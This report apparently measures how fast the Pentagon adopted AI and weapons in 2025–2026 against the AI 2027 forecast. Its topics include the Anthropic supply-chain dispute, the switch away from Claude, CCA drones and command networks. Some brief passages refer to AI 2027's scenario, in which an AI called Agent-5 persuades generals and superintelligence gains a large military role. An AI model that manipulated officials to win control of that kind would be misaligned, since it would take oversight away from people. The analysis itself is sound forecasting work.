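Some delays belong in more than one row. For example, a law requires operational tests of major weapons, but the length of the delay depends on the trials themselves.

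The 2026 war with Iran is a partial test of how a crisis affects Pentagon budgeting and buying. Congress still began the next fiscal year with a stopgap that barred new programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* concludes that the year's operations exposed thin munitions stocks, limited industrial capacity, slow buying of new technology, and slow changes to training and doctrine. The committee also doubts that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would fix these problems.

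It was a weak test, though, because the US was never in danger of losing its military position. If Congress believed China was months from a decisive advantage, it could appropriate money within weeks, as it did for Covid in 2020, and exempt whatever it liked from the usual rules. A crisis that frightened Congress and the generals enough could therefore remove most of the statutory and procedural delay, but AI 2027 shows Agent-5 persuading only the generals.

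Without a crisis, a very capable AI would help mainly with procedure. It could write the Navy's spending plan in an afternoon, but the White House would still receive it in December. The January 2026 strategy created a board that meets monthly and can waive rules. An AI could prepare every case for the board, but the board cannot waive statutes. AI could also replace some physical trials with simulations, but GAO found that few programmes have a proper digital twin, a virtual model of a weapon that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. An AI would first have to build these models, and somebody would have to check them against real equipment.

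Two parts of AI 2027 are fairly plausible given the Pentagon's budget cycle and buying rules. Giving senior officers access to Agent-5 in December 2027 needn't count as a new programme, because OpenBrain already has a contract. Network approval might take months, or weeks if the secretary insisted. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain buys the car factories itself, so conversion can begin without an appropriation, and the Pentagon would need money from Congress only when it bought the robots.

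The admiral's drones are a harder case because, even if Congress paid for them in January 2028 and the defense secretary waived every rule possible, the Navy would still have to get them built, test them in deep water and train their crews.

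## Frontier models in the Pentagon, 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has to wait for Congress and a shipyard to get undersea drones, but companies already sold general-purpose AI models, so those were easier to get. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four American developers: Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). According to the office's announcement, the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself.

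Some former officials doubted that the contracts would change much. In August, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) wrote in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the Pentagon remained "stuck in experimentation mode" with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon had just moved its AI office from the senior leadership into the research and engineering branch, and they thought the armed forces would take this as a sign that AI was not ready for use. Radha Plumb had run the office, so she had a stake in its standing.

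Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that about six months later Central Command ran one of the models, Claude, inside the Maven Smart System to generate and rank targets on the first day of the campaign against Iran. They put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Central Command only had to add a model to a platform its staff already used.

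### A chatbot for three million people

Most of the Pentagon's staff got their access through GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform that the department launched in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department plans to give leading models to all three million military and civilian personnel, at every level of classification. Gemini was the first model on the platform. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined only on 31 August 2026.

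Users' descriptions suggest that the platform had not yet changed their work much. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites one official who said staff could not bring a product into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. Another official pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this official could not build agents, connect the model to other software or use it inside an email inbox. The platform's task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July, so some units may have had better tools.

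### The January 2026 strategy

In a memo dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to speed up the adoption of AI (Department of War, 2026). The memo directs the AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It also sets up the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory rules. Commanders who leave AI out of their exercises risk a funding review. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

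In the memo, Hegseth wanted the force to go beyond access to AI and redesign its workflows and tactics as if today's AI had existed when officers first devised them. This is close to what integration means in this report. But he set deadlines for models, data catalogues and hiring plans, and asked only for quarterly reports on new ways of fighting. That is understandable, since it is much easier to count the days until a model is installed than to measure whether a brigade fights differently.

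In June the President repeated the one-month target in a national security memorandum, but security approval usually takes much longer. Courtney put the usual wait at three to six months or longer. Kane and Chaudhry say a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported a wait under six months. They don't say how many people answered. New versions of a model might still meet the target if the whole platform has been approved. But GenAI.mil took more than eight months to add its second and third suppliers, though adding a supplier is harder than updating a model.

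The board cannot remove some causes of delay by waiving paperwork, such as a shortage of engineers. A new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance, and accrediting the Pentagon's own computing centres takes 6 to 18 months. Testers are also scarcer since Hegseth cut the staff of the operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approval but keep a separate, independent test of whether each model works. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but the argument for testing doesn't depend on the institute's views, because operators tend to bypass tools they don't trust. Special operators in Somalia, for example, disconnected Maven's first algorithms.

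### Agent Network and the missing demonstrations

Hegseth's memo named seven "pace-setting projects". The most relevant to the scenarios is Agent Network, which is supposed to use AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon announced its launch on 25 June 2026. According to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026), the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Commanders still choose among the options, so the agents support their decisions rather than make them.

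All seven projects had to hold a first demonstration with real users by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had not said where the projects stood. The public therefore has no results to judge Agent Network by. The projects report monthly to the deputy secretary, so officials may have seen progress that they have not disclosed. But the Pentagon publicised Agent Network's launch two weeks before the deadline, and it would have had good reason to publicise a success.

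Some of the work on changing decisions is still at an early stage. In October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot in which AI helps decide how secret information is, a decision previously reserved for designated officials. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the first small-scale use is due within six months. If the pilot works, the system would become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions. This could matter a good deal to other AI projects, because excessive secrecy keeps useful data in separate systems, though the Pentagon also has about 140 million pages of paper waiting for review.

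### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed who could limit the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted the four developers to permit "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. The January memo had already called for "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days.

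The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on military operations and that a supplier should not add its own. Officials argued that the restrictions could make Claude unreliable when forces needed it. Anthropic replied that it supported national security work apart from the two prohibited uses, and later argued in court that the government was punishing it for opposing those uses publicly. Kane and Chaudhry think it is unwise to leave such policy decisions to a private company, but they also think the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge of appropriate use.

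Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

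On 3 March, Claude was formally found to pose a "significant supply chain risk" in Pentagon systems. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic products as soon as practical and within 180 days. In June, the President's memorandum required the Pentagon to end contracts with any company that limits how the department can use the technology.

Within hours of Hegseth's first order, OpenAI had announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. It said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the agreement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei apologised for an internal note attacking OpenAI's behaviour. NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports both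 remarks. According to Scientific American, the amendment added the surveillance limits that Anthropic had wanted, so it is unclear how much the two companies' final terms differed.

### Two courts and two laws

The government based its finding on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on all but one of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated unconstitutionally, with an "empty invocation of national security", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

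The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

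The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law covers attempts to "sabotage" a system, extract its data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read "manipulate" as arranging or controlling something, so a supplier's motive didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was about deception and didn't cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

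CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns that the majority's reading makes it riskier to sell to the military. It has an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. If companies can lose their other defence customers over a disagreement about terms, some may not bid. Others may accept terms more quickly, which would speed up adoption.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to grant it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Neither court ruled in time for the Pentagon to avoid switching.

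### How long it took to replace Claude

The dispute gives an unusually clear measurement of how long it takes to remove a frontier model that a military already relies on.

| Date in 2026 | Progress | Time since Hegseth's order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth allows six months for the handover | None |
| 17 March | The Pentagon's AI chief says it will take over a month just to start replacing the tools in use against Iran | Under 3 weeks |
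| 1 May | The Pentagon expands its approved suppliers for its most secret networks from one to eight | 2 months |
| Early June | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI are still in testing | Over 3 months |
| 10 September | About 90 percent of classified work has moved | 6½ months |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools | Just over 7 months |

Claude was hard to remove quickly. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that sources told CBS News the military used Claude in the Iran war after the order to phase it out. The March estimate comes from Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described the testing in June. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave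 the September figure to reporters, including Vincent, and said the rest would move by the end of that month.

BBC News Mundo reported in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's AI tools. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing them by the end of August but missed that deadline because Claude was running in several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), published by the South Korean site iNews24.

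OpenAI's deal came within hours, and full replacement took a little over seven months. Maven's work switched sooner than the rest. Michael said in September that it had switched "months ago", so the change probably happened by July, no more than about five months after the order. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to describe the move as a success. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but there are no published tests to compare with his account.

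The next replacement could take more or less time than the seven months this one took. A firm deadline, political pressure from the top and a choice of several rival models all helped the Pentagon. But it was also fighting a war, and it started with a single approved supplier on its most secret networks, which Michael called a mistake. With eight suppliers approved, a future switch should be quicker. However, agents that act inside many systems would probably be harder to replace than a model that answers questions, because each connection to other software would need new testing.

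Seven months is slightly longer than the race ending of AI 2027 allows between superintelligence and AI taking a large role in the armed forces. The comparison is imperfect because Agent-5 comes from a company that already supplies the Pentagon, and adding a model can be easier than removing one everywhere. Still, the Pentagon spent those seven months getting back to roughly the capability it already had, without having to retrain whole units or let the new models make decisions that people had made before.

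### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are among the first military uses of AI in the scenarios, and the public knows least about them. None of the seven projects in Hegseth's memo is a hacking project, but the memo also refers to special initiatives in classified annexes. By 2026 the best models could find and exploit serious flaws in real software, so military hackers have very likely at least tried them. Since May, those who work on the most secret networks have had eight approved suppliers to choose from.

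Anthropic's two prohibitions, on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans, did not include a general ban on attacking foreign computer networks, and public accounts of the dispute don't suggest that cyberattacks were a sticking point. This is consistent with the military having used Claude for cyberattacks, but doesn't show that it did. Any cyber unit that relied on Claude would also have had to replace it under the March order.

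Adoption could well be furthest along in cyber operations, because cyber units are small and can secretly test tools on copies of enemy software. Better models can also help these units find a way into an enemy's network, but a president or commander still has to approve the attack.

### The committee on AGI

In the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, Congress required the defence secretary to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study how AI more advanced than today's, including AGI, might develop, what rivals are doing, and how the Pentagon should adopt and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. The committee does not appear to have published anything by early December 2026.

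Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had not set up the protected testing environment, the model evaluation team or the AI governance subcommittee required by the same act, although all three deadlines had passed. The committee on AGI may have done better, since it needs little more than senior officials' time. But its findings would be of limited use without people who could test whether an advanced model was safe to deploy.

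### AI 2027's forecast against the record

The original version of AI 2027 put the Pentagon's first contract with a leading AI company in late 2026, with slow integration to follow. The actual contracts came more than a year earlier. Military use in some areas also moved faster than forecast. Claude was helping to produce target lists for a war by March 2026, but in AI 2027 the latest models are still kept out of command networks in August 2027. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed which version of Claude it used.

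The prediction of slow integration has held up better outside targeting. In September 2026 officials were still asking for basic features on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon had published no results from its flagship projects. Kokotajlo and colleagues correctly expected bureaucracy to be a problem, but they didn't foresee that the Pentagon would exclude a leading developer over a disagreement about terms. In their scenario, OpenBrain is never at risk of losing its place as the military's supplier.

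That possibility matters for the later part of the story, in which senior officers quickly get Agent-5 from an existing supplier. If Anthropic had reached superintelligence first in December 2026, the Pentagon would have been barred by its own order from using the model. A frightened government could reverse the order in a day, but it would then have to negotiate terms, put the model back on classified networks and reconnect it to the systems it had spent seven months removing Claude from. Anthropic could lose a lead of a few months before the generals had access to its model.

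## Collaborative Combat Aircraft and other autonomous drones

The Pentagon took seven months to replace one AI model with others on computers it already had. Autonomous weapons take longer because they require new hardware as well as software. The most advanced American example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters such as the F-35. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, it is meant to fly itself and carry out strikes, reconnaissance or jamming with minimal direction from the pilots it accompanies. The price is classified, but the programme's head puts it at no more than a third of an F-35's, or roughly $30 million.

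A CCA's autonomy is partial. People choose the mission and supervise it.

### From research drone to production contract

The CCA grew out of earlier experiments. Aviation A2Z (2026) traces one forerunner, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, to an Air Force research programme on aircraft cheap enough to lose. General Atomics, a drone maker, based its CCA heavily on its own flying prototype, the XQ-67A. TWZ's *200 NGAD Fighters, 1,000 Advanced Drones In USAF’s Future Plans* reported that early in the CCA programme the Air Force assumed a fleet of 1,000 CCAs, two for each crewed jet, so that it could start planning bases and training.

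In April 2024 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to build and test competing designs. Ground tests began in May 2025. General Atomics flew its aircraft that summer, 15 months after the award, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*. In April 2026 a General Atomics aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, and test flights of that design stopped for about six weeks, until the company had a software fix.

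On 17 June 2026 the Air Force chose both designs for production, four months ahead of schedule. It wants at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and in September it set a goal of 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The two aircraft are now called the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury.

Aviation Week reported that the Air Force expected to place the production order once the fiscal 2027 budget became law, but at the start of December Congress had passed only a stopgap. Anduril went ahead anyway. *Air Force Fighter Drones Fly Their First Exercise Outside the Test Range* (de Vries, 2026) reported that its Ohio factory rolled out a first Fury in late July. In AI 2027, OpenBrain likewise goes ahead with its car factories.

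### How long each part takes

The parts of the work overlap, so their lengths add up to more than the total. In the table, "the end of the decade" means the end of 2029.

| Part | Dates | Length | What better AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and first aircraft | April 2024 to summer 2025 | 15 months | Design work, but less of the building |
| Flight test | From summer 2025 | About 11 months before the production decision, and continuing | Analysis, and some flights that simulation could replace |
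| Autonomy software | June 2026 to summer 2027, after earlier development | About 12 more months | Most of it |
| Production | June 2026 to the end of the decade | About 3½ years for 150 aircraft | Factory planning and, with robots, assembly |
| Squadron preparation | 2023 to the end of the decade | About 6 years | Planning and simulated practice |

Autonomy software would benefit most from better AI, partly because of how the U.S. Air Force buys it. According to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the Air Force buys the software separately from the aircraft and requires every supplier to follow a government-owned standard that lets one company's software run on another's aircraft. A superhuman coder could therefore improve existing aircraft. Six companies hold contracts, and three of them are competing in the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force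 plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. An AI developer without a contract would probably have to work through one of the six.

Better AI might also have found the fault behind the April crash sooner, perhaps in simulation. It would help less with preparing squadrons to use CCAs. An Experimental Operations Unit has been working out how to use the aircraft since 2023 and became the equivalent of a full squadron in June 2025, according to Air Combat Command. The U.S. Air Force has picked Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred location for a CCA readiness unit.

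In July 2026 the experimental unit flew both types from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, which de Vries describes as their first operation outside a formal test environment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) shows an airman refuelling a Fury there. Ground crews can study such work on a simulator, but they also need to practise on an aircraft. According to Trevithick's *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (2026), the Air Force was still preparing in September for the CCAs' first large-scale exercise, Emerald Flag.

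Starting this work early was sensible, because the Air Force can learn how to use the aircraft while factories are still building them. Officials first planned an expensive, stealthy aircraft for the next batch of CCAs, but wargames led them to reconsider, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. However, Novelly (2026) reports in *Up to six designs could move ahead* that this batch could remain in its concept phase until May 2027.

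### Replicator's shortfall

CCAs are large and costly, but the Pentagon has also tried to buy cheap drones in bulk. In 2023 it launched Replicator, which aimed to deliver "multiple thousands" of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. According to Steckler's Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, small drones that circle an area and then dive onto a target. Each costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000.

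Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, had paid for the program from the services' existing budgets because she wanted to move fast without creating new bureaucracy. This avoided the long wait for a new budget line but gave the services control. They insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the drones. Two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for the munition.

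Weak manufacturing capacity also held Replicator back. Better AI might have helped the committee choose a cheaper drone, but it would not have merged the two offices or given the Pentagon control of the services' money.

The next attempt, Drone Dominance, is bigger and offers over $1 billion in contracts. Aviation A2Z reports a goal of 300,000 drones by 2027. A Ukrainian drone that a human pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable won the first competition, so the Pentagon could meet its target without fielding many autonomous weapons. Steckler expects a similar split to continue, with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

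### The Carnegie study's eight barriers

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using drones as his example. He then considers what would happen to each in a total war with a country as strong as the United States.

| Barrier | Evidence from drones | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems might remain |
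| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones for over a decade | Strong at first, then weaker |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator's contracts and divided offices | Much faster |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Higher output, but some parts stay scarce |
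| Testing and evaluation | An uncrewed Navy helicopter spent six years in development and testing after its first flight | Faster, with a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | Replicator brought no new doctrine or organisation | Still complex, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Faster, but humans still approve |

The Shadow is the best of these cases because Steckler served in a squadron that used it. The drone took a long time to launch, could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle, and added to the pilots' workload. Some units deployed without their Shadows. Yet the Army kept pairing the drone with Apaches until 2025, and it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persevering with the Shadow. The Army had adopted the wrong system and then rewarded people for not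 complaining. Junior officers had spotted the problem, which an AI could also have found in the flight records, but they had no good way to tell anyone senior.

The study's main limitation for forecasting is that it describes the barriers without estimating how long each lasts. Steckler also acknowledges that drones are among the hardest cases. Gains can come much faster for software. He cites an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000.

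Steckler would put AI specialists in fighting units as well as headquarters, invest in small firms, including foreign ones, and abandon failed products quickly. He would also give soldiers an anonymous way to report systems that don't work. But he would keep some barriers. He would expand testing, set minimum standards for equipment, and keep people accountable for the use of force.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

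On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the Pentagon's scattered drone work under one four-star commander. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes it as the military's 12th combatant command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants it to both buy and use equipment, so that operators and engineers can change a drone quickly after seeing how it performs.

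A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its 30 November memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The team had until 4 December to direct the services on new career fields for robotics and has until 7 January to nominate a commander. Creating a new combatant command also requires a law. If Congress doesn't pass one, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

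Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that the Army ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October.

The new command, if it opens on time, will open about four years after Replicator began and three and a half years after the first CCA contracts. The US Navy set up its Bureau of Aeronautics before it had a carrier, but still took 22 years to integrate carriers.

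The career fields may matter more than the headquarters. Drone operators currently have no route to senior command like the one that drew ambitious officers into naval aviation. The Pentagon can create a job category quickly, but its specialists would need years to gain experience. In AI 2027's race ending, superintelligence arrives two months after the new command's target date.

### Scenario months and measured years

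The next table compares AI 2027 with some of these programmes, including two older ones that Steckler describes. These are THAAD, an Army system that shoots down ballistic missiles, and the MQ-8C, the Navy helicopter in the previous table.

| Weapon | What the interval covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| LUCAS attack drone | Contract to use in combat | Under 1 year |
| CCA | First contracts to 150 aircraft | Over 5½ years, if on schedule |
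| MQ-8C | Contract to clearance for operations | About 7 years |
| THAAD | Contract to first system in the field | 16 years |
| AI 2027, race ending | Superintelligence to new weapons in the field | 13 to 24 months |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | The same | 1 month |

The LUCAS shows that the race ending's pace is possible for a simple weapon, even without superhuman AI. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The LUCAS is a reverse-engineered Iranian Shahed, so the company had a proven design to work from. Small attack drones of the kind AI 2027 describes could plausibly arrive just as quickly.

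The scenario's new interceptors are more like THAAD, which failed tests for years. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The MQ-8C first flew a year after its contract, but an early first flight is a poor guide to when a weapon will be ready. Steckler chose both programs to show how long testing can take, so they probably took longer than average. But the comparison favors AI 2027 in one way, because the scenario's timeline starts at superintelligence, before anyone has designed the weapons or signed a contract for them.

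### What automated factories would change

None of these programmes had superhuman engineers, and the CCA's production plan is slow by industrial standards. To go from 150 aircraft at the end of 2029 to 500 at the end of 2032, factories would have to deliver about ten a month, while AI 2027 describes production of a million robots a month. A fighter-sized jet is harder to build than most robots, but automated factories could fall far short of that rate and still greatly increase the supply of drones.

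Automation would also make wages matter less, which are about ten times higher for American factory workers than for Ukrainian ones. Steckler thinks some components would still be scarce in a war because the US would need to have invested in making them years earlier. A superhuman designer might find substitutes, and AI-run factories might build the missing supply chain faster than he expects. But the AI boom also competes for factory capacity. A company that builds uncrewed ships told Steckler that it competes with data centres for Caterpillar engines, which the data centres use in their generators.

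Faster production would make some of the later steps harder. An army with a hundred times as many drones has to store and move a hundred times as many batteries, and keep the drones from jamming one another's signals or flying into its own helicopters and artillery fire. Better autonomy would help with some of this and remove much of the need to train pilots, who now spend at least a year learning to fly the Army's larger drones. Units would still need maintenance crews, launch equipment and commanders who know when to use the drones. Only a separate robot army, like the one in AI 2027's appendix, could eventually do without these crews, equipment and commanders.

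Ukraine's F-16s give some idea of how long it can take to field aircraft that have already been built. The pilots were experienced and the country was fighting for survival. The US agreed to the transfer in May 2023, but the first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. Politics probably caused some of that delay.

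Commanders can resist adopting new software even when nothing has to be manufactured. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based update because he was unsure about using the system in combat.

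## Joint all-domain command and control

An AI running a war would have to exchange data with ships, aircraft, vehicles and headquarters in every service, but many of their systems cannot connect to one another. The Pentagon calls its effort to connect them Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). "Joint" means that the services work together, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Demarest (2023) reports in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* that "Combined", which was added later, signals that the effort includes allies.

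Suppose an Army drone over the Pacific spots an enemy warship, and the only weapon in range is on an Air Force bomber. Under CJADC2, the drone's data would go to software that compares every available weapon, and the bomber's crew would receive the target's position in a form their own computers could read. People now do much of this by hand. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes "swivel chair" work in operations centres, where analysts read data from different systems on separate displays and retype it into another system.

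An AI commander would depend on this network for reports and orders. It could make better guesses than a human general from the same incomplete reports, but it could not know how much fuel a ship had left if the ship hadn't reported it. Human commanders partly compensate for broken communication links by telling subordinates the purpose of an operation and letting them work out the details. An AI could do the same, but it would then have to rely on the people it was supposed to replace.

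### From the first plans to the 2025 audit

The Pentagon set out its goals for joint all-domain command and control in 2019 and created a team in January 2020 to coordinate the work. The Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System, the Army has Project Convergence and the Navy has Project Overmatch. Planners at first wanted "every sensor-to-every shooter" connections. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

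A strategy and an implementation plan followed in March 2022. Ten months later, GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) found that the Pentagon had still not determined which existing systems to include or what new ones it needed. The Air Force's programme had not yet delivered any capabilities, according to Defense One's *Air Force 'Needs to Do More' to Address JADC2 Concerns, GAO Says* (2023).

In February 2024 Hicks announced a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2, a first version good enough to use and improve. Demarest (2024) reports in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* that this version grew out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which the Pentagon's AI office runs about every three months on working networks with live data. GAO reports that the office once connected two large systems so that planners could see immediately whether an operation would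 run into supply problems. Planners had previously gathered the operational and logistics information separately and combined it in slides.

The Pentagon published no measure of how far this version was from the full goal, and it still had none by the April 2025 audit. A requirements document from October 2024 listed 12 functions, such as tracking targets and sharing data with allies. But GAO found no framework for guiding spending or tracking progress, and officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 for fiscal 2025. It told GAO that its process for managing related programmes would provide the missing information as that process matured.

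CJADC2 is hard to forecast because it lacks metrics. AI developers can plot trends in computing power or test scores, but nobody has published the share of American weapons that can receive data from another service's sensors. The Maven Smart System has become the closest thing to a shared platform because every combatant command uses it, but it may not be able to exchange data directly with each command's ships and vehicles.

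### The Army's new network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the best current example of what replacing a network involves. It has four layers: data links, computers, a shared data layer and the applications soldiers use. For ten months, the defence companies Anduril and Lockheed Martin led teams that built rival versions in two divisions. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for both, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Williams (2026) reports in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* that the Army then had to get the two divisions working together on it.

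In July the Army tested NGC2 in a staged battle in the Mojave Desert. The platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Senior leaders called the test a success, but some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. An earlier version had made troops wearing combat gloves repeatedly type long passwords in moving vehicles. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that soldiers cooled overheating equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and that a new set of drones was not connected to the network.

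The Anduril contract, announced in October 2026, starts with $162.8 million, mainly to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. The Army also awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). I Corps hopes to have the system throughout the formation by the end of September 2027, but its commander told reporters that the pace depended on resources outside his control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Ceder puts the fiscal 2027 request at $904 million and Axios at $4 billion, perhaps because they count different things. In early December the government was still running on stopgap funding.

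If the funding arrives, the Army will have gone from the first divisional prototypes to one fully equipped corps in about two years, which is quick by Pentagon standards. On that schedule, I Corps would have had the complete network for only about nine months by mid-2028, when AI 2027 has generals giving Agent-5 a large role in the armed forces.

### Why connection is slow, and where better software would help

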